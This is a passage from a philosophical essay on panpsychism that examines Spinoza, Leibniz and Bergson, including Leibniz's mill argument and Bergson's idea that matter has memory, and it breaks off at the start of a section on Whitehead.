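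As evidence, Marrama quotes a letter in which Spinoza asks a correspondent to imagine that a moving stone thinks and knows that it is striving to keep moving. The stone would believe that it was free and moved only because it wanted to. Marrama concludes that Spinoza was willing to consider conscious stones. But it would be odd for Spinoza to ask his reader to imagine that a stone thinks if he believed he had already proved it. His purpose was to ridicule the human belief in free will, so the letter is weak evidence about whether he thought stones were conscious.

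Wilson, Bennett and several others doubt that Spinoza had a workable theory of consciousness. He can also be read as something less than a panpsychist in the modern sense. *The Cambridge Spinoza Lexicon* (2024) distinguishes versions of panpsychism in which everything perceives from those in which everything has experiences, and notes that Spinoza's place among panpsychists is disputed. If calling a thing "animate" means only that nature contains an idea representing it, Spinoza may have attributed representation to all things without attributing feeling to all of them. Lin makes the related point that Spinoza is "deflating the mind" rather than inflating ideas.

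The text clearly supports the claim that there is an idea corresponding to every thing, and it supports feeling in animals, including insects, but it doesn't settle whether a stone feels anything. Spinoza was asking how minds and bodies are related, and he did not draw the distinction philosophers now draw between representing a thing and having an experience.

We also couldn't learn whether stones have minds by watching them. Descartes took flexible, intelligent behaviour as evidence of a mind, but Spinoza thought that bodies behave as they do because of physical causes alone. According to *"A Thing Like Us": Human Minds and Deceitful Behaviour in Spinoza*, we recognise minds like our own by imitating the emotions of others. On this reading, when Spinoza calls some sceptics mindless, he means that they have minds we cannot identify with.

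### Knowing your own pancreas

Spinoza's account has an awkward consequence for human minds too. By 2p12, the mind must perceive everything that happens in its body, but I am not aware of my pancreas releasing insulin. Michael Della Rocca made this the standard example.

The usual reply is that I do perceive my pancreas, but so confusedly that I cannot pick the perception out. Spinoza says in 2p13s that we have only a very confused knowledge of our body. One reason is that I know my body only through the ways things affect it. When the sun warms my hand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, my idea mixes the state of my hand with the nature of the sun, and I cannot separate them. An idea of the pancreas would also be hard to pick out among thousands of others. Lin adds that this idea hardly influences the rest of my thinking, so I could be only very dimly conscious of it.

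Another reply limits what counts as happening in the body. In 2p24 Spinoza says the parts belong to the essence of the body only insofar as they pass their motions to one another in a fixed way. A change that affected how the whole body worked would then count, but a change inside one cell of the pancreas might not. Marrama, who cannot appeal to dim or unconscious ideas, depends on this reply. It seems to me insufficient on its own, because insulin affects how the whole body works, yet people don't notice its release.

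### Neither purpose nor chance

Spinoza holds that everything has a mind but that nature has no goals. In the Appendix to Part 1 he dismisses purposes in nature as human inventions. He treats human purposes in much the same way. In 3p9s he says that we judge things good because we want them, rather than wanting them because we judge them good. Our wants have causes like everything else, and we think we are free because we know what we want but not what made us want it.

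Spinoza also says that nothing in the universe is contingent (1p29) and that God could not have produced things in any other way or order (1p33). In his view, we call an event contingent only because we don't know its causes. Ideas are determined as much as bodies are, so a worm's mind is as determined as its movements.

The objection that panpsychism would bring purposes back into physics, or let particles choose where to go, therefore does not apply to Spinoza. His strict necessity (1p29) fits badly with the view that some quantum events happen by chance, but someone who holds that view can give up 1p29 and still believe that each event has a mental side.

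## Leibniz: a world built from perceiving units

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) met Spinoza in Holland in 1676 and was still arguing against him almost forty years later. In 1715 he wrote that Spinoza would be right that there is only one substance "if there were no monads" (quoted in Donald Rutherford's *Monads*). A monad is a simple substance, meaning one without parts. Leibniz thought that nature contains infinitely many monads and that each is something like a mind. He reached this view partly through physics, after finding a mistake in Descartes's laws of motion, and partly by asking what makes something one thing. He never set out the whole system in one book. Roger Ariew and Daniel Garber explain in their edition of his *Philosophical Essays* (1989) that he preferred to write essays and letters on particular problems, and that he left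 some of the most famous unpublished.

### The falling weights

Many mathematicians measured the force of a moving body by its quantity of motion, the mass times speed that Descartes thought was conserved. In a short 1686 paper, *A Brief Demonstration of a Notable Error of Descartes*, Leibniz compared a one-pound body that falls four ells (an old unit of length) with a four-pound body that falls one ell.

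Leibniz assumed that a falling body gains just enough force to carry it back up to where it started. He also assumed that raising one pound by four ells takes as much force as raising four pounds by one ell, which is reasonable because both amount to lifting one pound by one ell four times. A one-pound body that falls four ells must therefore land with the same force as a four-pound body that falls one ell. Galileo had found that the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so a body that falls four times as far takes twice as long and lands at twice the speed. The figures below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Physics*, with the slower body's speed as the unit.

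| Body | Fall | Speed on landing | Mass × speed | Mass × speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pound | Four ells | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four pounds | One ell | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Mass times speed gives the heavier body twice the force of the lighter one, so it cannot be the right measure. If nature conserved this quantity of motion, people could get work from nothing. Suppose the four-pound body passed all its quantity of motion to a one-pound body, which would then move at speed 4. The height a body can climb grows with the square of its speed, so the one-pound body could rise sixteen ells, although the original fall was only enough to raise it four.

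In 1686 Leibniz measured force by the height to which it could lift a weight. In later works he called mass times speed squared "living force", and physicists now call half of this quantity kinetic energy. Leibniz held that living force is not lost when two lumps of clay collide and stop, because their small parts absorb it and go on moving. Nineteenth-century physicists said something close to this about heat.

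### Why extension is not enough

In the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, written the same year, Leibniz concluded that because force is "something different from size, figure, and motion", there must be more to bodies than the extension Descartes allowed them. Robert Sleigh found this step puzzling, since mass times speed squared is a combination of size and motion. In *Force and the Nature of Body in Discourse on Metaphysics §§17-18* (1997), Paul Lodge replies that Leibniz never meant the falling weights to prove this conclusion. In a letter of 1698, Leibniz said that the same conclusion would follow whatever measure of force was correct. The example showed Cartesians that they had confused force with quantity of motion, which made them readier to doubt the rest of their theory of matter.

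Leibniz needed other arguments for the conclusion itself. In a letter of 1687 he pointed out that we measure a body's force by what it will do later, but the force must exist now. A stone in a sling already tends to fly off before it is released. Motion is only change of place, and nothing changes place at a single instant. If all the variety in matter depended on motion, as Descartes said, matter would be perfectly uniform at every instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares this to a film in which every frame is blank, so running the frames in order would not produce a picture.

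Leibniz also argued from collisions. He thought that merely extended bodies would not resist being moved, so a pebble that hit a boulder would carry it along without slowing down. He had proposed laws of this kind in 1671, and then needed a complicated account of small particles to explain why nobody sees this happen. He later concluded that bodies have a natural resistance to motion, in proportion to their size. A Cartesian could answer that God simply decreed the laws we observe. Leibniz replied that if bodies obeyed laws that did not come from their own powers, every collision would be a miracle. This reply depends on his own definition of a miracle, which a Cartesian need not accept.

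Leibniz was right that physics needs more than geometry. Physicists today ascribe mass, charge and energy to matter, and physicalists accept all of these. A compressed spring also has force, but nothing so far suggests that it perceives anything. Leibniz held that whatever changes must contain something active by its own nature, and he needed a different argument to say what that something was.

### The argument from unity

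Leibniz developed this argument in letters to the French theologian Antoine Arnauld in 1686 and 1687. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every body has parts, and these have further parts without end.
2. A thing with parts is an aggregate, and it has only the reality that it borrows from its parts.
3. If all the parts were aggregates too, there would be nothing to borrow from.
4. So if bodies are real at all, there must be true units in them, which have no parts.
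5. Everything extended has parts, so the true units are not extended.

Leibniz summed up the principle behind the second step as "what is not truly *one* being is not truly one *being* either". An army is many soldiers, even if they always march in perfect step. An atom is not truly one being either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that we can distinguish its left half from its right half even if nobody can pull them apart. Mathematical points have no halves, but no number of them adds up to something extended.

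The fifth step is open to doubt, because being able to distinguish two halves in thought does not show that the halves came first and made up the whole. Spinoza thought that extended substance could not be divided at all. Rutherford also objects that the argument shows only what must exist if bodies are real. Leibniz admitted that we have only a "moral certainty" that they are, meaning that it is safe to act on but cannot be proved. His fallback was that even if bodies were only appearances, experiences of them would change, and something would have to explain that change.

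The argument also does not show that the units are like minds. In the 1680s Leibniz seems to have used it to defend living animals, each with a body and a soul, as the true units. His later choice of bodiless units depended on the further idea that the soul is our best example of a single thing that contains variety. He wrote in the *Monadology* that even the least thought we are aware of involves variety in its object. That makes minds a natural model for the units, but he had not ruled out other kinds of unit.

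### Monads and their perceptions

Leibniz began to use the word "monad", from the Greek for unity, as a technical term around 1695. The *Monadology* (1714) calls monads "the true atoms of nature". They have no shape or size, and they are not in space, which Leibniz took to be only a system of relations. They cannot be put together from parts or fall apart, so only God can create or destroy them.

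Each monad must still have some variety in it. Otherwise no monad could change or differ from the others, and Leibniz believed that no two things are exactly alike. He used the word "perception" for a state in which a monad, though it has no parts, represents many things. By "represents" he meant that it corresponds to them in an orderly way, as a map corresponds to a city or a score to a piece of music. Besides perceptions, a monad has only what Leibniz called appetition, the striving that takes it from one perception to the next.

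Tim Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, notices a gap in this argument. A thing without parts might have several properties without representing anything, as a musical note has both a pitch and a loudness. Leibniz probably thought that a thing's ordinary properties could change only if its parts moved, and a monad has no parts.

The word "appetition" also suggests more purpose than Leibniz could show. Jonathan Bennett (2005), in *Leibniz's Two Realms*, finds nothing truly purposive in it, since a monad only passes from state to state under laws that God gave it. Leibniz often described what souls do in terms of goals and of good and evil, but his basic theory accounts only for the regular order in which their states follow one another.

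Leibniz believed that every monad represents the whole universe. He thought that matter fills all of space, so that each body is affected by every other, and that each monad represents the rest of the world by representing its own body. On this view, your mind is representing every grain of sand on Mars, to use the Internet Encyclopedia's example. You don't notice because almost all perceptions are too faint and confused to stand out. Leibniz illustrated this with the roar of the sea. Someone on a beach hears the roar but cannot pick out the sound of each wave, though each must contribute to it. He also argued that a perception can arise naturally only from an earlier perception, so when we wake from a dreamless sleep and become conscious of things, we must already have been perceiving without knowing it. This broke with Descartes, who held that we are conscious of everything in our minds.

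Leibniz distinguished three grades of created monad by how distinct their perceptions are. Bare monads, such as those in plants and stones, have only confused perceptions, a condition he compared to a stupor. The souls of animals have perceptions distinct enough to remember, so a dog that has been hit with a stick runs away when it sees one. Unlike Descartes, Leibniz thought that animals feel pain and pleasure. Minds like ours can also reflect on themselves as an "I" and grasp necessary truths, such as those of mathematics. Even so, he thought that in three quarters of our actions we rely on memory alone, as animals do.

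It is not entirely clear whether Leibniz put experience at the base of nature. If a bare monad is permanently in a state like dreamless sleep, it may represent the world without feeling anything, which would make Leibniz a panpsychist about representation more than about experience. His example of the roar of the sea suggests the opposite, because each faint sound helps make up something we feel.

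### Pre-established harmony

Leibniz said that monads have no windows, so nothing can enter or leave them. He used the doctrine of pre-established harmony to explain why pain still follows a pinprick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* breaks this doctrine down into three claims. First, no created substance really causes a change in another. Second, apart from its first state and any miracles, each state of a substance comes from an earlier state of that same substance. Third, God set up all created substances at the creation so that their states would always match.

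According to Leibniz, when a pin pricks you, the pain comes from an earlier state of your soul, not from the pin. Likewise, when you want to raise your arm and it goes up, an earlier state of your body moves it. Some of Descartes's followers, such as Nicolas Malebranche, also denied that mind and body affect each other, and said that God produces the pain each time the pin goes in. Leibniz thought this required endless miracles, whereas in his own account God acted only once.

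Leibniz denied that substances act on each other because he thought something would have to pass from one to the other, and a monad has no parts to give or receive. But influence need not always involve a transfer. The same reasoning would also imply that God cannot act on monads, though Leibniz believed that God does.

The doctrine let Leibniz include minds in his account of the world without changing physics. He thought that everything in a living body, once it exists, happens mechanically, and he told his readers not to use the soul to explain the details of plant and animal life. To that extent he agreed with today's physicalists about causal closure. He could still call your decision the cause of your arm's movement, but he meant only that your soul expresses distinctly what other things express more confusedly.

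On this theory, though, your perceptions would be just the same if God had created your soul and nothing else. Leibniz admitted that God could have done so, but thought that a wise God would not. In 1698 he joked that there are no solitary substances because "They are monads, not monks." A reader who does not share his confidence in God has no explanation of why the perceptions of billions of separate souls should agree.

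### Organisms and heaps

Leibniz did not think a heap of sand has a mind. There are monads everywhere in the heap, but none has the heap as its body, so the heap is a mere aggregate. Under Spinoza's rule, a tightly packed crate of oranges might count as one individual. Leibniz would have found this rule much too broad, because the pressure of the oranges on one another is only a relation, and he held that relations exist only in the minds that consider them.

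An organism has one dominant monad, its soul or something like a soul, which perceives the organism's body more distinctly than it perceives anything else. The body consists of smaller living things, each with its own dominant monad and a body of still smaller living things, and so on without end. An animal can replace all its matter over time and remain the same animal, because its identity depends only on the dominant monad.

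Leibniz found it hard to say whether an organism is one thing. The French Jesuit René-Joseph de Tournemine objected that harmony explains why soul and body agree, but not how they are united. Leibniz answered that he had no idea what such a union could be beyond the agreement. With another Jesuit, Bartholomew Des Bosses, he discussed a "substantial bond" that would turn many monads into one substance, but he decided the case for it rested on religious faith. In his final view, an organism, too, is an aggregate, though a specially ordered one. It differs from a heap because one of its monads has a point of view on the world that belongs to the whole body.

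Monads are not parts of bodies, because unextended things cannot add up to an extended one. Leibniz compared a body to a rainbow, which looks like a single coloured arch but results from many drops of water. As Rutherford objects, the drops are in the sky and cause the colours we see, whereas monads are not in space and cause nothing in us. In other letters, Leibniz said that matter is only what monads' perceptions agree in representing. He seems never to have settled how matter depends on monads, so he left the relation between mind and matter almost as puzzling as before.

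### The mill

Leibniz's best-known argument against the materialists of his day is in section 17 of the *Monadology*. He imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts that push one another, but "never find anything to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that we should look for perception in simple substances and not in machines.

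Put like this, the argument seems to beg the question. A mechanist believes that parts pushing one another explain perception, so pointing out that the mill contains nothing else doesn't refute him. But Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, thinks that Leibniz was relying on our inability to conceive of a mechanical explanation. In the *New Essays*, a reply to Locke that he finished in 1704, Leibniz accepted that we should not deny things merely because we don't understand them. He thought we may deny what is absolutely inexplicable, however, because God would not create a world with arbitrary connections.

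It is hard to tell the two apart. As Duncan points out, Leibniz had just used the same reasoning against Newton. He could not conceive of any mechanical way for matter to attract other matter, and concluded that it has no natural power to do so. He was wrong about gravity, so we have reason to distrust his judgement of what is inexplicable. He also wrote in 1702 that saying one cannot conceive of something proves nothing unless one shows where it conflicts with reason.

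In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge (2014) finds such a conflict in Leibniz's definition of perception. On that definition, to perceive is to represent many things in a true unit. A machine always has parts, so no machine can perceive. This reading avoids the charge that Leibniz was arguing from ignorance, but it gives a materialist no reason to accept that only something without parts can perceive. Duncan agrees that Leibniz believed this. He suggests that it was Leibniz's own explanation of why machines cannot perceive, and that Leibniz used the mill to persuade people who did not share his definition.

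Lodge finds a third argument in other texts by Leibniz: perceiving is an action, whereas mechanical matter is purely passive. This is the weakest of the three arguments today, because physicists no longer think of matter as passive.

Many philosophers now read Leibniz's mill argument as an early statement of the hard problem of consciousness. Crane objects that Leibniz was writing about perception, most of which he thought unconscious, and that he was arguing against the idea that anything composite could perceive. Margaret Wilson suggested that the argument was about the unity of consciousness, the way seeing green and smelling cabbage can belong to one experience. Lodge rejects her reading for the same reason as Crane, since in Leibniz's view bare monads perceive without being conscious.

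Physicalists also reply that a visitor inside the mill is too close to its parts to see whether the whole perceives. John Searle pointed out that someone small enough to walk around inside a water molecule would find nothing wet there, yet the molecules explain why water is wet. Perception might similarly belong to the machine as a whole without being found in any of its parts.

Leibniz had considered the opposite worry about scale, that the important parts might be too small to notice. He wrote that we would do no better with "eyes as penetrating as you like", because a mill and a finer machine differ only in degree. To answer Searle, a Leibnizian would have to let the visitor step back and study a complete plan of the mill. Someone with a complete plan of how water molecules move could work out that they slide past one another and cling to surfaces, which is all that being wet consists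 of. The visitor could likewise work out everything the machine does from the plan of the mill. Leibniz granted that this might include "the most wonderful things in the world", but denied that it would include perceiving them.

This answer is stronger for felt experience than for perception as Leibniz defined it. The plan could show that states inside the machine correspond in an orderly way to things outside it. Leibniz accepted that mirror images and traces in the brain correspond to things in this way, and by his definition they fall short of perception only because they lack a subject without parts. The plan does seem to leave open whether the machine feels anything, and a physicalist has to explain why. Adding gravity and other forces to the pushing wheels probably wouldn't help. Duncan, who thinks Leibniz went wrong about gravity, doubts that non-mechanical forces would make the mind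 any easier to explain.

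## Bergson: matter with a memory of its immediate past

Leibniz's monads change constantly, but each only passes through a series of states that God fixed at the creation. The French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941) thought that a view like this gives time no role, because if the whole future is already settled, it hardly matters that it takes a while to arrive. Bergson first trained in mathematics, and before the First World War he was so famous that his lecture in New York caused a traffic jam on Broadway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson* (2004). He wanted to show that time makes a real difference to what exists, and this led him to attribute a kind of memory even to inert matter.

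### The melody and the clock

Bergson called time as we live through it "duration", and compared it to hearing a melody. The earlier notes have stopped sounding, but they still affect how you hear the present one. If a singer holds a note too long, you notice because the whole phrase sounds different, not because you have measured the note. Duration is a continuous change in which the past carries on into the present. No moment can recur exactly, because the second time you would also remember the first.

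Clock time is different. When we say a minute has passed, we mean that a pendulum has swung sixty times. To count the swings, we have to keep them apart and set them side by side in thought, like sixty points on a line. Bergson thought anything laid out like this is really space. The pendulum only ever has its present position, and its swings form a series only for someone who remembers the earlier ones. We can therefore use a clock to find out which events coincide with which positions of the hand, but not what happens in between.

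Bergson concluded that if everything in the universe sped up together, physicists could keep all their equations, but conscious beings would notice the change. This follows only if minds keep their own pace. If our experience sped up along with our brains, we would notice nothing. Bergson's example of a melody shows convincingly what hearing is like, but it doesn't show that physical time works the same way.

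Dolbeault notes in *Panpsychism in Bergson and James* that Bergson's first book, *Time and Free Will* (1889), left open whether matter has a duration of its own. Bergson later decided that it does, and he was still defending that view when he debated relativity with Einstein in 1922.

### Matter as images

*Matter and Memory* (Bergson, 1991), first published in French in 1896, defines matter as a totality of "images". Bergson used "image" for a thing that exists by itself and has the qualities we perceive in it, not for a picture in the mind. He agreed with most people that a table is still there when nobody is looking at it, and that the table itself is brown and hard.

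Murayama, in *Bergson's Arguments for Matter as Images in Matter and Memory*, explains the problem this was meant to solve. Realists such as Descartes start from physics, allow matter only geometrical properties, and then cannot say where colour comes from. Idealists such as Berkeley start from appearances such as colour, which change as we move, and put them in the mind. They then struggle to explain why physicists can predict what things will do when nobody perceives them. Bergson put back into matter the qualities that Galileo had moved into the soul. If colours already belong to matter, nobody has to derive them from something colourless.

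Bergson also argued that because the brain is only a small part of the material world, it is absurd to think that changes in it could produce our picture of the whole. Murayama finds five arguments in the first chapter and thinks that together they make a substantial case, but he also reports A. R. Lacey's complaint that reasoning of this type "appears to beg the question". The complaint seems fair, since a part can represent the whole, as a map on a wall in London can show all of London. Bergson's argument works only for someone who already believes that a brain would have to contain whatever it represents.

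### What the brain is for

Bergson had a better reason for doubting that the brain produces pictures. In a reflex, the spinal cord turns a stimulus directly into a movement. The brain can direct the same stimulus into any of several movements, or hold it back. Bergson thought the brain and spinal cord differed only in complexity, and he compared the brain to a telephone exchange, which connects callers or keeps them waiting but adds nothing to what they say.

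Bergson held that perception serves action. Everything around you affects your body, and your body lets most of these influences pass through. You perceive the aspects of things that you might do something about. A simple animal that has to touch its prey before it can react perceives very little else, whereas one that can wait and choose perceives things at a distance. Perceiving is therefore selecting from what is already there. Bergson called this selection, considered apart from memory, "pure perception", and held that it takes place in the object itself.

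Bergson drew the odd conclusion that an unconscious particle perceives more than we do, because it receives and passes on influences from the entire universe without selecting any of them. He noted the likeness to Leibniz's monads, which also mirror the universe.

The theory has trouble with errors and delays. Bergson blamed illusions on the memories we mix into everything we perceive, which may explain why a reader misses a misprint. It is harder to see how my perception of a distant star can be in the star if the star burned out before its light arrived.

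He also denied that the brain stores memories. He compared the brain to a nail on which a coat hangs. The coat falls if you pull out the nail, but you can't infer the coat's shape from the nail's. He relied on medical cases in which people with damage to a particular part of the brain had lost the use of language. They found it harder to recall a whole class of words, rather than losing separate recollections one by one, as if the damage had blocked their access to memories that still existed.

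Later evidence counts against this part of his theory. In 2012 neuroscientists reported labelling the cells that were active while mice learned to fear one cage, and then making the mice freeze in a different cage by switching those cells back on. It is simpler to conclude that changes in the brain preserve the memory than to answer, as Bergson could, that the cells only give access to it.

### Twenty-five thousand years of red

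So far Bergson had treated perception as if it were instantaneous, but every real perception takes time, and he thought that memory is at work even in the shortest of them. His example is one second of red light. Red light vibrates about 400 trillion times a second. (The English translation gives "400 billion", using the old British billion, which is a million million.) He took from the physiologist Sigmund Exner a figure of 0.002 seconds for the shortest gap between two events that we can notice. He then imagined someone who lived through the vibrations one at a time, with a gap of that length between each and the next:

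- 400,000,000,000,000 vibrations × 0.002 seconds = 800,000,000,000 seconds
- 800,000,000,000 seconds ÷ about 31,600,000 seconds in a year = about 25,300 years

We see all of this as a single patch of red. Bergson inferred that to perceive is to contract an enormous number of physical events into one moment of our life. Different beings might contract more or less than we do, so there is no single rhythm of duration. A mind with a much higher "tension", as he called it, might take in the whole of human history in a very short time. If we could slow down instead, the red would grow paler and spread out into successive impressions, each closer to a pure vibration. He thought we already notice something like this in very deep notes, where we can almost hear the separate beats.

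This was Bergson's answer to how colourless motion could cause a sensation of colour. The vibrations already have something like the quality of red in an extremely diluted form, and memory concentrates it. As Dolbeault reads him, human perception only intensifies qualities that already exist in matter.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone remembers the vibrations. A camera with a long exposure blends thousands of positions of a headlight into one streak, and nobody supposes the film remembers them. The cells in the retina are far too slow to follow individual vibrations of light, so no record of each vibration reaches the brain for memory to contract.

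Mixed colours are a further difficulty. The yellow a phone screen produces by mixing red and green light can look exactly like light of a single yellow wavelength. If the yellow we see were already present in the vibrations, two such different sets of vibrations should not look the same. Physiologists explain the match by how the two lights affect the eye's three types of colour-sensitive cell. Bergson could say that the qualities in matter are only distantly related to the colours we see, but he would then be giving up much of the common-sense view he started from.

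### Does a stone need a memory in order to last?

The red-light example concerns what our memory does to matter. Bergson also argued that matter has a memory of its own, partly because things last. He reached this argument while attacking the idea that the brain stores memories. A brain could preserve a memory only if the brain itself lasted from one moment to the next, and he asked how it manages to do so. Dolbeault sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

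1. Matter tends to persist.
2. We cannot understand this unless the past of matter continues into its present. Otherwise the universe would die and be miraculously reborn at every moment.
3. So we cannot understand it without supposing that matter has some kind of memory.
4. So we may adopt the hypothesis that matter does have one.

The memory needs to reach back only to the moment before. Dolbeault admits that the last step is a leap from what we can understand to what exists, but he thinks the hypothesis is worthwhile because it makes the physical world more intelligible.

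The second step is the weak one. Descartes had accepted something close to the alternative that Bergson found absurd, since he thought God keeps the world in existence by the same act that created it. A physicalist needs neither God nor memory, because she can say that a stone's state at one moment, together with the laws of nature, leads to its state a moment later. Or she can say that the stone's history is one continuous process, and that we create the puzzle by cutting it into moments and then asking what joins them.

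Bergson would have welcomed the second of these replies. In a lecture of 1911 he said that the preservation of the past is "nothing else than the indivisibility of change". But if preservation is only that, calling it memory adds very little. A cushion keeps the shape of the last person who sat on it without remembering them. Bergson could say that our own memory is the only surviving past we know from the inside, and so our best guide to the others, but this doesn't show that the others involve any inner experience.

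The argument does count against the idea that the world is a string of separate instants. Leibniz made a similar point when he said that nothing moves at a single instant. Dolbeault reports that Bergson took velocity at an instant to involve a kind of anticipation of what comes next. Physicists define this velocity by where the body is just before and just after, which refers to a stretch of time but doesn't require the body to anticipate anything. Bergson's reasoning therefore supports process philosophy better than panpsychism.

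### Are the laws of nature habits?

His other argument starts from the regular behaviour of matter. An experienced driver changes gear the same way each time without thinking. Bergson distinguished this motor memory, which repeats the past in our actions, from memory proper, which recalls particular events and their dates. He wrote that matter "repeats the past unceasingly", and that it acts out its past, whereas a mind would imagine it.

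Dolbeault treats this as an argument from analogy. Bits of inert matter react to one another immediately and always in the same way. Living things also react automatically at times, and then a motor memory produces the reaction to something they perceive. So perhaps inert matter has a simple motor memory too, and perceives what it reacts to. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar shortly before Bergson.

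Dolbeault thinks the hypothesis explains something that physicalists leave unexplained. They treat the regularities of nature as a brute fact, and he thinks that appealing to laws of nature only gives the regularities another name. He has a point, because nobody has explained why electrons repel one another at all times and places. But a memory in the electron doesn't explain it either, because we would still have to explain why this memory always works in the same way, which is another regularity.

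The analogy is also weak. People acquire habits and can lose them, whereas electrons, as far as anyone knows, did not acquire their tendency to repel one another. Habits also vary from person to person, as when two drivers change gear differently, but all electrons repel one another in the same way. Dolbeault himself notes that the motor memory of matter, unlike that of living things, seems unable to evolve. We also understand a good deal about how habits form, and the explanation relies on nerve cells that obey the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry, so explaining those laws by habit would be circular.

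### Neutralised consciousness

The idea that matter perceives and remembers raises the question of whether it feels anything. Bergson called the material universe a consciousness in which everything balances and neutralises everything else. He had noticed that we are most aware of what we are doing when we hesitate, and that awareness fades as an action becomes automatic. Each part of matter passes on what it receives without hesitating and meets every action with an equal reaction, so nothing stands out. A living body can delay its response, which lets part of what was already there stand out and become a conscious perception.

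This explains why he thought that consciousness did not have to be created out of nothing when animals appeared, but it leaves unclear what existed before them. Two sound waves that cancel each other leave silence, although the air could have carried either one. If consciousness in matter cancels out in the same way, then matter has only a capacity for experience, and nothing feels anything until there are living things. Dolbeault thinks Bergson did ascribe felt qualities to matter. In support of this reading, Bergson writes in *Matter and Memory* that real movement has "something akin to sensation" in it.

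In *Creative Evolution* (1907), however, Bergson remarked that a falling stone does not feel its fall. Dolbeault takes this to be the usual distinction between an aggregate and its parts. On his reading, Bergson ascribed mental properties to the elementary parts of matter and to matter as a whole, but not to a stone.

### Life and the vital impetus

Inert matter in Bergson's philosophy resembles a mind, but it never does anything new. Each of its moments repeats the one before, and someone who knew enough could deduce the next. Living things can create, and Bergson thought they bring some indeterminacy into matter. Dolbeault explains the difference by the kinds of memory each has. Matter keeps only its immediate past and its fixed habits. Living things can also recover the distant past and contract many physical moments into one, which gives them more to draw on when they meet a new situation.

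*Creative Evolution* traces all living things to a single original impulse, the *élan vital* or vital impetus, which divided into different lines as it met resistance from matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bergson was rejecting two accounts of evolution. Mechanists thought each stage was already contained in the stages before it, and believers in a cosmic plan thought evolution was heading for a fixed goal. Both accounts settle the course of evolution in advance, so nothing really new can appear.

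He supported the idea with cases he thought natural selection could not explain. One species of wasp stings a caterpillar in nine nerve centres and then squeezes its head, which paralyses the caterpillar without killing it and keeps it fresh for the wasp's young. Bergson argued that such an instinct could not have grown by small accidental additions, since each addition would have required changes in all the rest. He was also struck by the scallop's eye, which resembles ours in several ways although the two lines of descent separated long ago.

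Biologists now have better explanations of both. A sting that only slows a caterpillar down is still useful, so selection can improve the behaviour a little at a time. Bergson reported that the wasp sometimes bungles the operation, which is easier to understand if the instinct developed in this way. Light behaves the same way everywhere, so selection tends to favour similar designs for eyes. In the 1990s biologists also found that animals as different as flies, squid and mice use versions of the same gene, *Pax6*, to build their eyes. Bergson was right to suspect that the resemblance had a shared cause, but that cause was an inherited gene.

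Bergson's vital impetus differs somewhat from the vital force that Driesch believed in and biologists later gave up. Bergson knew of results like Driesch's with sea urchins and took them to show that individuality is a matter of degree. He therefore doubted that each organism has its own vital principle. Experiments on embryos do not refute an impulse that belongs to life as a whole, but it is hard to think of any experiment that could. The biologist Julian Huxley joked that one might as well explain a railway engine by an "élan locomotif". Bergson's claim that nobody could have predicted the course of evolution has held up better, though unpredictable mutations and changing environments are enough to explain why nobody could.

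### Panpsychist, dualist or both?

Bergson called *Matter and Memory* "frankly dualistic" because it affirms that both matter and spirit are real. But he wanted to distinguish them by how they exist in time, and he explained the advantage by comparing them to two railway lines. If matter is in space and mind is not, the lines cross at a right angle and nothing can pass from one to the other. If matter and mind differ in how much of the past they retain, the lines join in a gentle curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dualism as a stage in his method, in which he first separates matter and spirit and then shows that they are two extremes of a single duration.

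Lovasz (2024), in *Henri Bergson and New Materialism*, goes further and finds in *Matter and Memory* a panpsychist theory on which matter itself is creative. Bergson gives this reading a little support near the end of the book, where he says that, for convenience, he had treated the course of nature as strictly necessary, and that this might need some qualification. But Lovasz also quotes a sentence that counts against the reading. In the opening pages, Bergson says that nothing really new seems to happen in the universe except through certain special images, of which the living body is the model.

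Dolbeault's view that Bergson was both a panpsychist and a dualist fits the texts better. For Bergson, matter has primitive perception and memory, but it still differs in kind from life. According to *Creative Evolution*, a "supraconsciousness" produced matter and life together, so life did not develop out of matter.

Bergson ascribed memory to matter to explain why it lasts and behaves regularly, whereas most panpsychists today ascribe experience to particles because they hope to explain where our own experience comes from. He thought that our minds come from the vital impetus and are not made of the small minds in matter. Anyone who accepts his account of matter but rejects the vital impetus still has to explain how minds like ours arose.

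## Whitehead: a world made of momentary experiences

Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) agreed with Bergson that time and change are basic. But Bergson had contrasted matter, which only repeats itself, with life, which creates, and Whitehead wanted to describe electrons and people in the same terms. He came to philosophy late, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead* reports a joke that the first philosophy lectures he attended were his own. He had taught mathematics since the 1880s and had written *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic, with Bertrand Russell. In 1924, when he faced compulsory retirement in London, he moved to Harvard as a professor of philosophy.

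### The bifurcation of nature

In *The Concept of Nature* (1920), Whitehead attacked what he called the bifurcation of nature. This theory divides nature into the unperceived molecules and electrons that cause our perceptions, and the things we do perceive, such as the green of the trees and the warmth of the sun, which the mind supposedly adds. Whitehead complained that "one is the conjecture and the other is the dream". He thought the red glow of a sunset should be as much a part of nature as the electric waves that explain it. He wanted philosophers of science to work out how the glow and the waves are connected, and thought they avoided this work by saying that the mind supplied the red.

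He admitted that his opponents had a strong point, because it is extremely difficult to fit the redness of a fire and the agitated molecules of carbon and oxygen into one system. He also deliberately left the perceiving mind out of the book, so he could say little about how the redness and the molecules fit together. In *Modes of Thought* (1938), he accepted that what we see, and where we see it, depends entirely on how our bodies are working. After that he could no longer treat the red as simply being in the sky, and he needed an account of nature that included the person looking at it.

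### Misplaced concreteness and simple location

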